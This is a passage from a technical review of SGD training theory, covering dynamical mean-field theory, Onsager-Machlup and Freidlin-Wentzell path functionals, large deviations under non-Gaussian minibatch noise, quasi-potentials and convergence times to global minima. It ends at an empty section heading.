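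In a wide network, the random matrices to average over are the initial weights. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022) carried out this average in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*. The same initial matrix W(0) carries activations forward, and its transpose carries errors backward. After the average, the contribution of W(0) to the input of a neuron has two parts. For layers of equal width and initial weights of variance σ²,

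χ(t) = u(t) + σ² Σₛ R(t,s) g(s)

in the form given by Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*. Here g(s) is the backpropagated gradient at the neuron in an earlier step, and R(t,s) is the response of activations in the layer below to the signal coming back through W(0). The Gaussian part u has a covariance of σ² times the correlation of those activations. As the width goes to infinity, the neurons in a layer become independent draws from this process.

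Lauditi and colleagues tested the equations on a tanh network with three hidden layers, which learned a quadratic function of one direction in a ten-dimensional input. The theory predicted how the correlations between features changed during training and how the largest eigenvalues of the hidden weights separated from the rest. Residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, also matched the theory. The bulk of their singular values stayed in place, while a few outliers moved in nearly the same way at every width, and networks of width 256 had dynamics similar to those of width 2048. The theory fitted ImageNet classification and GPT language modelling poorly. These tasks have many outputs, and training reshaped the whole bulk. The limit also holds the batch size and the number of steps fixed while the width grows, and large-scale training is far from those conditions.

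DMFT can model discrete updates directly, so it can describe effects that the SDE misses. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (Lavie, Lauditi and Pehlevan, 2026) studies SGD that fixes the length of every update. Its effective learning rate is η divided by the length of the gradient, so it rises as the gradient shrinks during training. A loss that would fall as t^(−1/2) under ordinary SGD falls as t^(−2) at first. In wide models with large batches, the speed-up ends when the effective learning rate reaches 2 divided by the largest curvature, the stability limit of discrete updates. With small batches, minibatch noise stops the rise earlier. Simulations of the model agreed closely with the DMFT curves. Experiments with linearised residual networks on CIFAR-5M also supported the predicted trends, but they are a weaker test because linearised networks do not learn new features.

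*Theory of learning of high-dimensional controlled non-linear dynamical systems (I)* (Urbani, 2026) extends the method to neural differential equations, in which depth is a continuous variable. The theory therefore has to describe how a signal changes through the network as well as how the parameters change during training. Urbani solves the equations numerically for a simple case in which a student system learns the parameters of a teacher, and compares the learning curves with simulations.

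These results describe averages and typical behaviour. They predict the loss or the feature correlations at a given step but don't rank individual training trajectories by probability.

### Doubled fields without noise

An action with auxiliary fields can also describe training without noise. In *Training time and depth as a 1+1 field theory of learning*, Holanda and Cunha (2026) build an action that reproduces the equations of deterministic training, including backpropagation. An ordinary action for one set of variables does not produce friction, so they use two copies of the parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and set them equal after deriving the equations of motion.

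For gradient flow, the connection to the response field is close. Let θ be the mean of the two copies and w their difference. Apart from a term that depends only on the end points, their Lagrangian becomes

−w·(θ̇ + ∇L(θ)) + terms of third order in w

The difference w corresponds to θ̂, and varying it gives θ̇ = −∇L. The action lacks the quadratic term −(η/2)θ̂ᵀCθ̂, the only term through which noise enters, so it determines one trajectory from each starting point and assigns no probabilities to the others.

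They test this deterministic content numerically. For a small residual network trained with momentum, the flow derived from the action matched ordinary training to within 4 × 10⁻¹¹. They build on *Backpropagation as Dirac-bracket dynamics of dissipative training* (2026), which restricts its formalism to deterministic training on the full dataset. That paper also notes that the doubling is the classical limit of a formalism that does describe fluctuations, and proposes it as a starting point for a theory of stochastic training.

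## Two meanings of the most probable trajectory

Typical runs stay close to gradient flow, but a run that crosses from one minimum to another does not, and its most probable trajectory is less obvious. Every individual path has probability zero under the SDE, so "most probable trajectory" needs a definition. Both standard definitions use a tube, the set of all runs that stay within a distance r of a smooth path φ for the whole time t. A tube has a positive probability, which depends on r and on the noise strength η. Onsager-Machlup theory shrinks r to zero at fixed η, while Freidlin-Wentzell theory, which Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed around 1970, shrinks η to zero at fixed r.

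### A thin tube at fixed noise

As r goes to zero, the probability of every tube goes to zero too, but the ratio between two tubes has a limit. For constant noise C = σ²I, the tubes around φ and ψ satisfy

P(tube around φ) / P(tube around ψ) → exp(−(S_OM[φ] − S_OM[ψ])/η)

with the Onsager-Machlup functional

S_OM[φ] = ∫₀ᵗ [|φ̇ + ∇L(φ)|²/(2σ²) − (η/2)ΔL(φ)] ds

The drift is −∇L, so the last term is η/2 times its divergence. The path that minimises S_OM is smooth, unlike the rough paths of real runs. Duan and colleagues therefore stress that the minimiser describes the most probable infinitesimal tube, not a sample path.

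Kappler and Adhikari (2020), in *Stochastic action for tubes*, turned the functional into something measurable. They solved the Fokker-Planck equation inside the tube, removing every run that touches the edge, and expanded the rate of removal in powers of r. With one parameter, the exit rate is

π²ησ²/(8r²) + Λ_OM/η + terms of order r²

where Λ_OM is the integrand of S_OM. The first term is the rate at which pure Brownian motion leaves the tube. It grows without limit as r shrinks, which is why a single path has probability zero, but it is the same for every path and cancels in ratios. In simulations of a double well, the first two terms were enough when r was a tenth of the distance from the barrier to a minimum. At half that distance the r² term mattered, and at 0.7 the expansion broke down and produced negative probability densities.

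In *Experimental measurement of relative path probabilities and stochastic actions* (2020), Gladrow, Keyser and colleagues made this measurement on a colloidal particle half a micrometre wide in a water-filled channel with two optical wells. They compared a path that crosses between the wells in 20 seconds with one that rests in a well. No recorded trajectory stayed in the tube for the full 20 seconds, so they joined short recorded pieces end to end, which is valid if the motion is Markov. The difference in exit rates, extrapolated to r = 0, and the most probable crossing path both agreed with the Onsager-Machlup functional and clearly disagreed with the version that lacks the divergence term. This confirms the theory of thin tubes for a real particle, but it doesn't settle whether a thin tube is the right thing to ask about.

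### A fixed tube as the noise vanishes

The Freidlin-Wentzell functional is the same integral without the divergence term:

S_FW[φ] = ∫₀ᵗ |φ̇ + ∇L(φ)|²/(2σ²) ds

It is infinite for paths that start in the wrong place or have no square-integrable velocity. Its meaning comes from a large deviation principle, a pair of bounds on the probability of any set of paths as η → 0. In the form that Chiarini and Fischer (2012), in *On large deviations for small noise Itô processes*, give, every closed set F and every open set G satisfy

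lim sup η log P(run in F) ≤ −inf S_FW over F

lim inf η log P(run in G) ≥ −inf S_FW over G

Two paths count as close if they are close at every moment. The upper bound requires closed sets and the lower bound open ones because some sets are too thin to have positive probability. For example, the paths that end at exactly θ = 1 form a closed set with a finite least action, but the probability that a run belongs to it is zero. The upper bound still holds for this set, and the lower bound does not apply because the set contains no nonempty open set. For paths that end at 1 or above, the two bounds coincide and determine the exponent.

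Freidlin-Wentzell estimates determine probabilities only up to what Yan (2026), in *Basic introduction to Freidlin-Wentzell theory*, calls logarithmic equivalence. Two probabilities are equivalent in this sense if η times the difference of their logarithms goes to zero as η does, even when one is a hundred times the other. For example, suppose L = θ²/2 and σ = 1, θ starts at the minimum, and P is the probability that θ is at least 1 at t = 3. The least action S_FW is 1.002, and the exact η log P is −1.249 at η = 0.1, −1.038 at η = 0.01 and −1.007 at η = 0.001. At η = 0.01, P is still about 36 times smaller than exp(−S_FW/η).

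For a tube of fixed radius, the path of least action inside the tube determines the exponent, and this path need not be the one at the centre. If the tube contains the gradient flow path, the least action is zero and the probability of staying in the tube tends to one.

### Two wells of equal depth

The divergence term creates a paradox. Suppose a loss with one parameter has two equally deep minima, with curvatures 1 and 4, and both wells are quadratic over the range that runs usually reach. Let σ = 1 and η = 0.1. At equilibrium, the Gibbs density is equally high at both minima, and its width around each is proportional to 1/√h, where h is the curvature. The well with curvature 1 therefore holds twice as much probability as the well with curvature 4.

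A path that rests at either minimum has S_FW = 0, so the two paths rank equally in Freidlin-Wentzell theory. The Onsager-Machlup weight of a resting path is exp(ht/2), which is larger for the sharp well by a factor of exp(1.5t). This factor is 4.5 after one unit of time and 3.3 million after ten.

Wider tubes show where the preference comes from. The exit rates below come from solving the Fokker-Planck equation in each well. The last column compares the chances that a run drawn from equilibrium stays in the tube around each minimum for one unit of time.

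| Tube radius r | Exit rate, wide well | Exit rate, sharp well | Sharp tube relative to wide tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| limit 0 | infinite | infinite | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.0006 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.00015 | nearly 0 | 0.5 |

Runs in the wide well have a standard deviation of 0.22, against 0.11 in the sharp one. They soon leave a thin tube around the minimum but stay in the same well. The wide well has room for more thin tubes, and comparing a single tube in each well ignores their number. That number is the entropy lost in the limit r → 0. Once the tube is wide enough to hold nearly all the runs in both wells, the ratio settles at its equilibrium value of one half. Longer stays require wider tubes to reach this value. Over ten units of time, a tube of radius 0.5 still favours the sharp well by a factor of 2.3,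 because runs in the wide well have more time to reach the edge.

### Paths that wait in the wrong place

The preference does more damage when a path has time to choose where to wait. Write ε = ησ²/2 for the temperature. The wait for an escape from a minimum grows exponentially in 1/ε, and the duration that Pinski and colleagues chose, 1/ε, is far shorter. They proved that in the limit ε → 0 the Onsager-Machlup minimiser rests on critical points of the loss for almost the whole time and jumps between them. Its cost is

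(sum of the costs of the jumps) − (time average of ΔL)

and its weight is exp(−cost/(2ε)). Along a gradient path, up or down, a jump costs the difference in loss between its ends. The depth of a well thus enters only through the jumps, and ΔL alone decides where it pays to wait.

In the two-well example, suppose that a barrier of height 0.5 separates the wells and that the path must begin and end at the wide minimum. At η = 0.1 the duration 1/ε is 20. Staying at the wide minimum gives a total of −1. Going to the sharp well, waiting there and coming back involves four jumps that add 0.5 each and a wait that adds −4, for a total of −2. The minimiser is therefore the path that makes the trip, and the limiting formula gives the tube around it exp(10), or about 22,000, times the weight of the tube around the path that stays. But the wait for a single crossing is of order exp(10), so in 20 units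 of time almost every real run with these end points remains in the wide well.

Pinski and colleagues warn practitioners about such pitfalls, and in earlier computations they had already found minimisers that concentrate at saddle points. The problem gets worse with longer durations. *The Graph Limit of The Minimizer of The Onsager-Machlup Functional* (2020) points out that the functional has no lower bound as the duration goes to infinity, because each extra unit of time spent at a minimum lowers it by (η/2)ΔL. The minimisers' routes can still converge along a subsequence, so their geometry may be usable even when their timing isn't.

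In *Gaussian approximations for transition paths in Brownian dynamics*, Lu, Stuart and Weber attribute the lost entropy to the order in which the limits are taken. They add that when two routes cross equally high barriers, the functional always ranks the one with steeper confining walls as more probable. To fix this, they replace the single best path with the Gaussian distribution over paths that is closest to the true distribution in Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ). The Gaussian's mean serves as the most likely path, and its covariance describes the spread around that path.

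For the same long durations, they showed that the objective for the best Gaussian tends to a sum of two terms as the temperature falls. The first is the Freidlin-Wentzell action of the mean path. The second penalises the fluctuations, and it vanishes when the Gaussian's restoring force matches the Hessian along the mean path. The two can match only where the Hessian is positive definite, so waiting at a saddle or a maximum adds a penalty. Waiting at either minimum in the example adds none, so the sharper one is no longer favoured. However, this most likely path has no explicit formula at finite temperature and has to be computed numerically.

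### Agreement at a fixed duration

These problems disappear if the duration stays fixed while the noise vanishes. The two functionals then differ by (η/2)∫ΔL ds, which goes to zero for any given path. That alone does not guarantee that their minimisers approach each other, but Selk and Honnappa (2022), in *The Small-Noise Limit of the Most Likely Element*, proved Γ-convergence. This implies that if a sequence of Onsager-Machlup minimisers converges to a path as η → 0, that path minimises the Freidlin-Wentzell functional. The minimisers do converge under an extra condition that stops them from running off to infinity. Earlier work, including the two analyses above, treated SDEs, while the new theorem covers any distribution with a density relative to a Gaussian one, under mild conditions. That includes SDEs whose drift depends on the past. It excludes noise that varies with θ, because the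 noise strength can be determined from a path's roughness, and varying noise strength therefore rules out such a density.

As the noise tends to zero, the minimisers of the two actions converge, but the relative probabilities of tubes do not. The exponents −S_OM/η and −S_FW/η differ by ½∫ΔL ds, however small the noise. In the two-well example, the probabilities of the thin tubes differ by a factor of exp(1.5t) at both η = 0.1 and η = 0.0001. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Data-driven method to learn the most probable transition pathway*, note that the two actions differ even as the noise tends to zero and coincide only after rescaling.

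Gladrow and colleagues computed where the two minimisers agree for their particle. For fast crossings, the minimisers agreed even at room temperature, because the kinetic term outweighs the rest at high speed. The estimated limit was about 14 seconds, so the 20-second crossing in the experiment was too slow for them to agree. For durations above about 100 seconds, they disagreed at every temperature tried, because the Onsager-Machlup path spends part of that time resting near a minimum, where the velocity and the force are so small that the divergence term still matters.

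### The same order as SGD's finite steps

For SGD there is a further reason to distrust the divergence term. It is proportional to η, and so is the correction for finite steps, which replaces L with L + (η/4)|∇L|². To first order, putting this modified loss into the Freidlin-Wentzell Lagrangian adds

(η/(2σ²)) (φ̇ + ∇L)ᵀ(∇²L)∇L

Dividing by η turns the divergence term and the finite-step term into factors that stay the same size as η shrinks, so an action that includes only one of them is inconsistent.

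Including both is still not enough. For L = θ²/2 and σ = 1, the exponent for a climb from the minimum to 1 was −1/η for the plain SDE and −1/η + ½ for SGD with Gaussian noise. With the modified loss it is −1/η − ½, which is further from the SGD value. The noise also needs a correction. To match the mean and variance of SGD after every step, a linear SDE needs, to first order, a decay rate of h(1 + ηh/2) and a noise variance of σ²(1 + ηh). The stronger noise raises the exponent by about 1, to the value for SGD. This is consistent with the theorem of Li and colleagues that the modified loss makes the SDE accurate to second order, because omitting the noise correction changes ordinary averages only by order η², but changes the probability of a rare event by a constant factor.

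The noise correction also removes the bias toward sharp wells. If SGD starts at a minimum, the density of ten further iterates at the same point is equal in both wells, because each step contributes a factor of 1/√(2πη²σ²) regardless of curvature. For the plain SDE, observed at the same ten times with η = 0.1, the density is 4.0 times higher in the sharp well, and with the modified loss it is 5.4 times higher. The SDE's restoring force acts continuously and narrows the spread during each interval, while SGD computes its gradient only once per step, so nothing narrows the spread within a step.

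This also explains why different discretisations can lead to different most probable paths. Gladrow and colleagues show that the true short-time densities of the SDE, evaluated along a smooth path, always lead to the Onsager-Machlup functional. Selk and Honnappa mention numerical work in which the simplest scheme, Euler-Maruyama, led to the Freidlin-Wentzell path and a trapezoidal scheme led to the Onsager-Machlup path. An SGD update with Gaussian noise is exactly an Euler-Maruyama step of length η, and its path density has no divergence term. In Langevin training, the divergence term is proportional to the temperature and the finite-step errors are proportional to the step size, so the user can make the steps small enough for the Onsager-Machlup functional to be accurate without shrinking the divergence term.

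### When the noise varies with the parameters

Chiarini and Fischer cite textbook theorems that establish Freidlin-Wentzell theory for state-dependent covariance, which the SDE model of minibatch noise has. Theorem 5.3.1 in Freidlin and Wentzell's book allows the noise to vary with the state, provided that the drift and noise are bounded and uniformly continuous and that the noise never becomes arbitrarily weak in any direction. Section 5.6 of Dembo and Zeitouni's textbook drops the last condition. Its functional integrates |w|²/2, where w is the driving noise, and doesn't use the inverse of C, so directions without noise need no special treatment. These theorems contradict a remark by Veiga and colleagues that the rigorous theory covers constant covariance and that extending it to state-dependent covariance is, to the best of their knowledge, an open problem.

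The earlier model with L = θ²/2 and C = θ² gives a check. Staying at θ = 1 for one unit of time has an action of ½. If P is the probability that a trajectory starting at θ = 1 has θ ≥ 1 at t = 1, the exact value of η log P is −0.537 at η = 0.01 and −0.505 at η = 0.001, and it approaches −½ as η goes to 0.

Dembo and Zeitouni assume bounded noise, which excludes this model and linear regression, where the noise grows with the prediction errors. Chiarini and Fischer cite a 2011 theorem by Baldi and Caramellino that requires only local Lipschitz continuity and a limit on growth, both of which linear regression satisfies. The gradients of a deep network can grow faster than linearly in θ, so one would first have to show that training runs stay in a bounded region, or study them only until they leave it.

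Chiarini and Fischer also let the drift and the noise depend on η, as long as both converge as η → 0. *Forward Backward Stochastic Differential Equations* (2012) states the classical theorem in a similar form. The functional depends only on the limits, so the modified loss, the noise correction and the shift between the Itô and midpoint conventions do not affect the exponent.

Varying noise is harder to handle in the Onsager-Machlup approach. *Sojourn probabilities in tubes and pathwise irreversibility for Itô processes* (2020) reports that nobody had yet found an explicit formula for the exit rate from a small tube of constant radius in two or more variables. The functional without the divergence term therefore has the firmer mathematical basis for minibatch noise.

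## Large deviations of SGD: from trajectory costs to convergence times

The Freidlin-Wentzell functional gives the right exponents for the SDE, but not necessarily for SGD, because minibatch noise is non-Gaussian and the probability of a long climb depends on more than the variance. Finite steps do not cause the problem, since Ibayashi and Imaizumi prove that SGD with Gaussian noise and the corresponding SDE have mean exit times with the same exponent as η → 0.

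### The cost of a velocity for any noise

Let g be the minibatch gradient at θ, a random vector with mean ∇L. In a short training time Δt, SGD makes m = Δt/η updates. The parameters hardly move during that time, so the m gradients are almost independent draws from one distribution, and the velocity is minus their average. The probability of an unusual velocity is therefore approximately the probability that an average of m independent draws takes an unusual value.

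For any vector p, Markov's inequality gives an upper bound:

P(−p·(average of g) ≥ p·v) ≤ exp(−m[p·v − ℋ(θ, p)]), with ℋ(θ, p) = log E[exp(−p·g)]

The function ℋ is the Hamiltonian, the logarithm of the moment-generating function of −g. The tightest bound uses the p that maximises the bracket, and the maximum is the Lagrangian:

Λ(θ, v) = max over p of [p·v − ℋ(θ, p)]

Λ is the convex conjugate of ℋ. By Cramér's theorem, the bound has the correct exponent, so a velocity v has a probability of about exp(−mΛ) = exp(−ΛΔt/η). Multiplying these probabilities over successive stretches gives exp(−S/η), where the action S is again the integral of Λ.

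For Gaussian noise, ℋ = −p·∇L + ½pᵀCp. Then p·v − ℋ is largest at p = C⁻¹(v + ∇L), which gives the quadratic Lagrangian ½(v + ∇L)ᵀC⁻¹(v + ∇L). For other noise, ℋ also has terms of third and higher order in p. Small departures from gradient flow involve only small p, so the Lagrangian is nearly quadratic for them whatever the noise. The SDE therefore describes typical fluctuations well even where it gives the wrong probabilities for rare ones.

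This approach is older than deep learning. Qian and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Large Deviations Analysis For Regret Minimizing Stochastic Approximation Algorithms*, trace it to Kushner's work on decreasing step sizes with Gaussian noise and later work by Dupuis and Kushner on more general noise. For SGD with a constant learning rate, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, prove a path large deviation principle with this Λ. They compare SGD with a continuous path on which each random draw acts for a time η. The distance between the two paths is at most proportional to η, and a theorem from Freidlin and Wentzell's book applies to the continuous one. The result allows discrete noise, such as the noise from a finite set of minibatches.

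*Convergence, Sticking and Escape* (2025) points out that large-deviation methods need light-tailed noise, meaning that E[exp(c|ξ|)] is finite for every c > 0. This always holds for a finite dataset at a fixed θ, because the noise is bounded. With fresh data from a heavy-tailed distribution, a single very large gradient could carry a run over a barrier, and the probability of that need not fall exponentially in 1/η.

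For batches of one from n examples, the Lagrangian has a concrete form. If example i makes up a fraction qᵢ of the draws, the cost per unit of time is

Σᵢ qᵢ log(nqᵢ)

for the cheapest mix of examples that produces the required velocity. This is the relative entropy between the actual mix and the uniform one. Expanding it around qᵢ = 1/n gives (n/2)Σ(qᵢ − 1/n)², the cost in the SDE. But the SDE has no rule against negative qᵢ, so it also permits velocities that no mix of real examples could produce.

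### Coin-flip noise

Suppose there is one parameter and the noise is σ or −σ with equal probability. Let r = (v + L′)/σ be the departure from gradient flow in units of σ. The Hamiltonian is −pL′ + log cosh(σp), and its convex conjugate is

Λ = ½[(1 + r) log(1 + r) + (1 − r) log(1 − r)]

Gaussian noise with the same variance gives r²/2.

| Departure r | Cost with Gaussian noise | Cost with coin flips |
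|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0313 | 0.0316 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| 0.75 | 0.281 | 0.316 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| above 1 | r²/2 | infinite |

The largest possible departure is σ, which requires all m flips to come out the same way and has probability 2⁻ᵐ, or exp(−0.693m). A run climbs only if the departure exceeds the gradient, so no run can climb a slope steeper than σ. Under the SDE, however, a run can climb any slope with finite action.

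Larger batches do not make the SDE more accurate for large deviations, even though the average over B independent draws is closer to a Gaussian than a single draw is. The Hamiltonian for a batch of B is B times the single-draw Hamiltonian at p/B, so its convex conjugate is exactly B times the single-draw Lagrangian. The SDE's quadratic Lagrangian also grows by a factor of B. The ratio between the two at a given velocity is the same for every batch size, and so is the steepest slope that a run can climb.

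Skewed noise can make rare events more common than the SDE predicts, whereas coin flips make them rarer. Suppose one draw in ten pushes the parameter uphill by 3σ and the other nine push it downhill by σ/3, which gives mean zero and variance σ². An average uphill push of σ then requires 40% of the draws to be uphill. The rate function for this average is 0.311, compared with 0.5 for Gaussian noise. Yan finds that the Gaussian approximation also makes fast excursions look too improbable for a process that jumps up and down by single units at random times, because the true rate function grows as |v| log|v|, more slowly than v².

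### The quasi-potential

We compare destinations rather than paths using the quasi-potential Φ(θ, θ′), the least action over all paths of any duration from θ to θ′. It is zero if gradient flow leads from θ to θ′. If θ is a minimum, the mean time a run takes to leave a region around it grows as exp(Φ/η), where Φ is the smallest quasi-potential from θ to any point on the region's edge.

One can find Φ without computing any paths. Yan derives an equation for it by considering the last short step of an optimal path. If that step has velocity v and lasts δt, the rest of the path must have reached θ′ − vδt at the least possible cost, so

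Φ(θ′) = min over v of [Φ(θ′ − vδt) + Λ(θ′, v)δt]

Expanding to first order in δt gives min over v of [Λ − v·∇Φ] = 0, which by the definition of ℋ is the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

ℋ(θ′, ∇Φ) = 0

A constant Φ always solves the equation too, so we need Φ's definition as a least action to pick the right solution. For Gaussian noise, the equation is ½∇ΦᵀC∇Φ = ∇L·∇Φ. If C = σ²I, the solution from a minimum is 2/σ² times the rise in loss, which is the action of climbing along the reversed gradient flow.

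For coin-flip noise with σ = 1 and the loss L = θ²/2, the equation becomes log cosh(p) = pθ, where p is the derivative of Φ. Solving for p and integrating it from the minimum gives the following costs.

| Destination θ | Gaussian noise | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0639 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.275 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

The last row follows from the update rule, which replaces θ with (1 − η)θ + η or (1 − η)θ − η, so a run that starts between −1 and 1 always stays there. The most probable climb is also no longer the reversed gradient flow. At θ = 0.5 the climb's speed is 0.34 rather than 0.5, because coin flips make large pushes relatively improbable.

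The error matters most for crossings between minima. For the double well L = (θ² − 1)²/4, with barrier height ¼ and σ = 0.5, the minimum action needed to reach the top is 2 with Gaussian noise and about 3.04 with coin flips. At η = 0.1 the exponents are −20 and −30.4, so the SDE overestimates the frequency of crossings by a factor of about 30,000, ignoring prefactors. The steepest slope between the minima is 0.385. If σ is smaller than that and the learning rate is small, a run with coin-flip noise never crosses, but the SDE still predicts a finite waiting time.

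### Noise that follows the curvature

Even with Gaussian noise, the quasi-potential is proportional to the loss only in special cases. Consider a loss with two directions,

L = (h₁x² + h₂y²)/2

and constant noise with variance c₁ in x and c₂ in y. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation gives

Φ = h₁x²/c₁ + h₂y²/c₂

If the noise is proportional to the curvature, as it roughly is in linear regression, the curvatures cancel in Φ. With h₁ = c₁ = 10 and h₂ = c₂ = 1, the loss has narrow elliptical contours, but Φ = x² + y² has circular ones. At L = 0.5, Φ is 0.1 in the steep direction and 1 in the flat one, so at η = 0.01 a run is exp(90) times more likely to reach that loss in the steep direction than in the flat one. If the same total noise were spread evenly, Φ would be 0.18 in both directions.

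*Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* isolates the effect of noise direction by using a loss with equal curvatures, x² + y². The noise variances are μ and 2 − μ, so the total noise is always 2. The quasi-potential is 2x²/μ + 2y²/(2 − μ). The barrier to leaving the unit disk is its smallest value on the unit circle, which is 2/μ for μ > 1. Concentrating nearly all the noise in one direction lowers this barrier from 2 to about 1.

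The paper tests this with simulations at a noise strength of η = 0.1, each lasting 1,400 units of training time. The run with μ = 1.9999 left the circle and the run with equal noise did not. This agrees with the exact mean exit times of the two SDEs, which are about 3,300 for μ = 1.9999 and 6.4 million for equal noise. But 3,300 is longer than the simulation, so the μ = 1.9999 run had only about a one in three chance of leaving, and a single run is weak evidence for the exponent.

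### A graph of critical points

Over a very long run, SGD spends most of its time near minima and occasionally moves from one to another. Azizian and colleagues reduce this motion to a graph whose nodes are the connected sets of critical points, including saddles and maxima. The edge from i to j is weighted by the quasi-potential Φᵢⱼ, and a run near i goes to j next with a probability of about exp(−Φᵢⱼ/η).

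Such a process behaves like a Markov chain on the nodes. The long-run probability of a state in a finite Markov chain is proportional to a sum over spanning trees. In each tree, every other node has exactly one outgoing edge and all routes lead to the state in question. The tree's weight is the product of its transition probabilities, which here is exp(−(total cost of its edges)/η). At small η the cheapest tree dominates, so define the energy

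Eᵢ = the lowest total cost of a spanning tree that leads to i

Azizian and colleagues prove that the long-run probability of being near i is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/η), up to an error in the exponent that is small compared with 1/η. They also show that runs are exponentially unlikely to be far from all critical points, and that runs visit every saddle or maximum exponentially less often than some minimum. Unlike many earlier results on avoiding saddles, this last result does not require the saddle to have a direction of strictly negative curvature.

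A minimum can have a high barrier around it without having a low energy. Yan gives an example in which a net rotation drives a system with three stable states on a circle. The state with the highest escape barrier does not have the highest long-run probability, because it is also hard to reach from the other two.

For constant Gaussian noise, C = σ²I, the energies are Eᵢ = 2Lᵢ/σ² up to a constant, so the long-run distribution of SGD itself is again the Gibbs distribution. This follows because the cost of going from i to j exceeds the cost of going back by 2(Lⱼ − Lᵢ)/σ². The minimum-cost trees leading to i and to j contain the same connections, with the edges on the path between i and j reversed, so their costs differ by 2(Lᵢ − Lⱼ)/σ². With σ = 1 and η = 0.02, a minimum whose loss is 0.1 lower than another's is more probable by a factor of about exp(10).

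When the noise varies from place to place, the point with the lowest energy may not be the point with the lowest loss. *Quasi-potential as an implicit regularizer for the loss function* constructs two equally deep wells with the same curvature. The noise is almost entirely in one direction in the first well and almost equal in both directions in the second. The minimum action needed to leave is about 1 for the first well and about 2 for the second, so in the long run SGD is about exp(1/η) times as likely to be in the second well as in the first.

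The loss in that example is flat outside the wells, so without an outer wall a run could drift away indefinitely and no long-run distribution would exist. The simulations, at η = 0.2, are again single runs. The mean exit times are about 30 and 600 units of training time, and the runs lasted 220, so a run that starts in the second well and is still there at the end is weak evidence of that well's long-run share.

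Azizian and colleagues also treat noise whose variance is proportional to both the loss and the curvature, a pattern that other researchers had measured in deep networks. In one dimension, take L = L₀ + hx²/2 and C = σ²hL. The quasi-potential is then

Φ = (2/(σ²h)) log(L/L₀)

Raising the loss from 0.01 to 0.1 requires the same action as raising it from 0.1 to 1, and this action is inversely proportional to the curvature. The general result is a lower bound of this form on the energies of all the other critical sets. A flat minimum can therefore have the lowest energy even if it is not the deepest.

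To illustrate the long-run distribution, they ran SGD on Himmelblau's function, a standard test problem with two parameters and four minima. They plotted the density of 1,000 samples after 20,000 updates with η = 0.01 against the prediction. All four minima have a loss of exactly zero, so the comparison does not test whether SGD is more likely to end up in deeper minima.

These theorems could not have been proved using the SDE. The guarantees of Li and colleagues cover a fixed training time, but the SDE takes a time exponential in 1/η to settle into its long-run distribution. Azizian and colleagues point out that the known bounds on the difference between SGD and the SDE are too weak to be useful over such times.

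### The time to reach the global minimum

The long-run distribution does not say how long a run takes to find the best minimum. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, answer that question with the same graph. Let τ be the number of updates until a run comes within a distance δ of a global minimum. For any tolerance ε > 0, and for small enough δ and η,

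exp((E − ε)/η) ≤ E[τ] ≤ exp((E + ε)/η)

where the E in the exponents is an energy that depends on the starting point. The informal version is E[τ] ≈ exp(E/η). The bounds are tight in the exponent only. With ε = 0.05 and η = 0.01, each allows an error of a factor of 150.

In a Markov chain, the mean time to reach a target is a ratio of two sums over graphs. At small η, one term dominates each sum, so E is the difference between two minimum costs. The first is the minimum cost of a set of edges that leads every node to the target. The second, which is subtracted from the first, is the minimum cost of a set with one edge fewer in which the start has no route to the target.

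The theorem has several conditions:

- The loss and the length of its gradient must grow without limit far from the origin, and the gradient must be Lipschitz.
- The critical points must form a finite number of connected sets.
- The noise must have an invertible covariance everywhere, light (sub-Gaussian) tails, and a size that grows at most linearly with |θ|.
- Every transition cost Φᵢⱼ must be finite.
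- For the lower bound, the global minimum must also attract nearby runs strongly enough.

The earlier theorems on the long-run distribution have similar conditions, but require only that the gradient be large enough compared with the noise far from the origin. Coin-flip noise can violate the condition on transition costs, since a slope steeper than σ makes some of these costs infinite. *Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that, for the SDE, the mean exit time from a minimum is infinite without noise, and that guaranteeing a finite exit time requires some condition that keeps the noise from degenerating.

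### Traps away from the direct route

One might expect the convergence time to depend on the barriers between the start and the global minimum. A minimum on the far side of the start can matter more. Azizian and colleagues demonstrate this with a modified version of the three-hump camel function, a test problem with two parameters. It has three minima in a row with a saddle between each pair. The run starts in the middle one, the global minimum is on one side, and a trap is on the other. Evaluating the function as printed gives these approximate heights:

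| Critical point | Loss |
|---|---|
| Global minimum | −7.2 |
| Saddle towards the global minimum | 1.6 |
| Starting minimum | 0 |
| Saddle towards the trap | 0.8 |
| Trap | −3.3 |

With Gaussian noise of variance σ², each unit of climb costs 2/σ². The direct route requires a climb of 1.6. But the saddle towards the trap is lower, so at small η nearly every run falls into the trap first. Getting out takes a climb of 4.1. Back in the middle, the run is again more likely to return to the trap than to go on, and the difference of 0.8 between the saddles sets the odds. The total is 4.9, which is the height of the far saddle above the trap:

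E = 2(1.6 + 3.3)/σ²

The height of the saddle in front of the trap cancels out of the exponent of the mean convergence time, because with a higher saddle fewer runs would enter the trap but those that did would take longer to leave. If that saddle were at 2.6, almost all runs would go straight to the global minimum, in a time with the exponent 2(1.6)/(ησ²). A small fraction would still fall into the trap and stay there so long that the mean would keep the exponent 2(4.9)/(ησ²). In such a landscape, the mean convergence time is a poor estimate of how long a typical run takes.

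The same thing can happen on the way to the first minimum. If a run enters a distant trap at the start with probability exp(−0.3/η), and leaving that trap takes time exp(1/η), the trap adds exp(0.7/η) to the mean. A second theorem in the paper removes this effect by averaging only over an event whose probability is exponentially close to one. The exponent then depends on the minimum whose basin contains the starting point.

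### The three-hump-camel test

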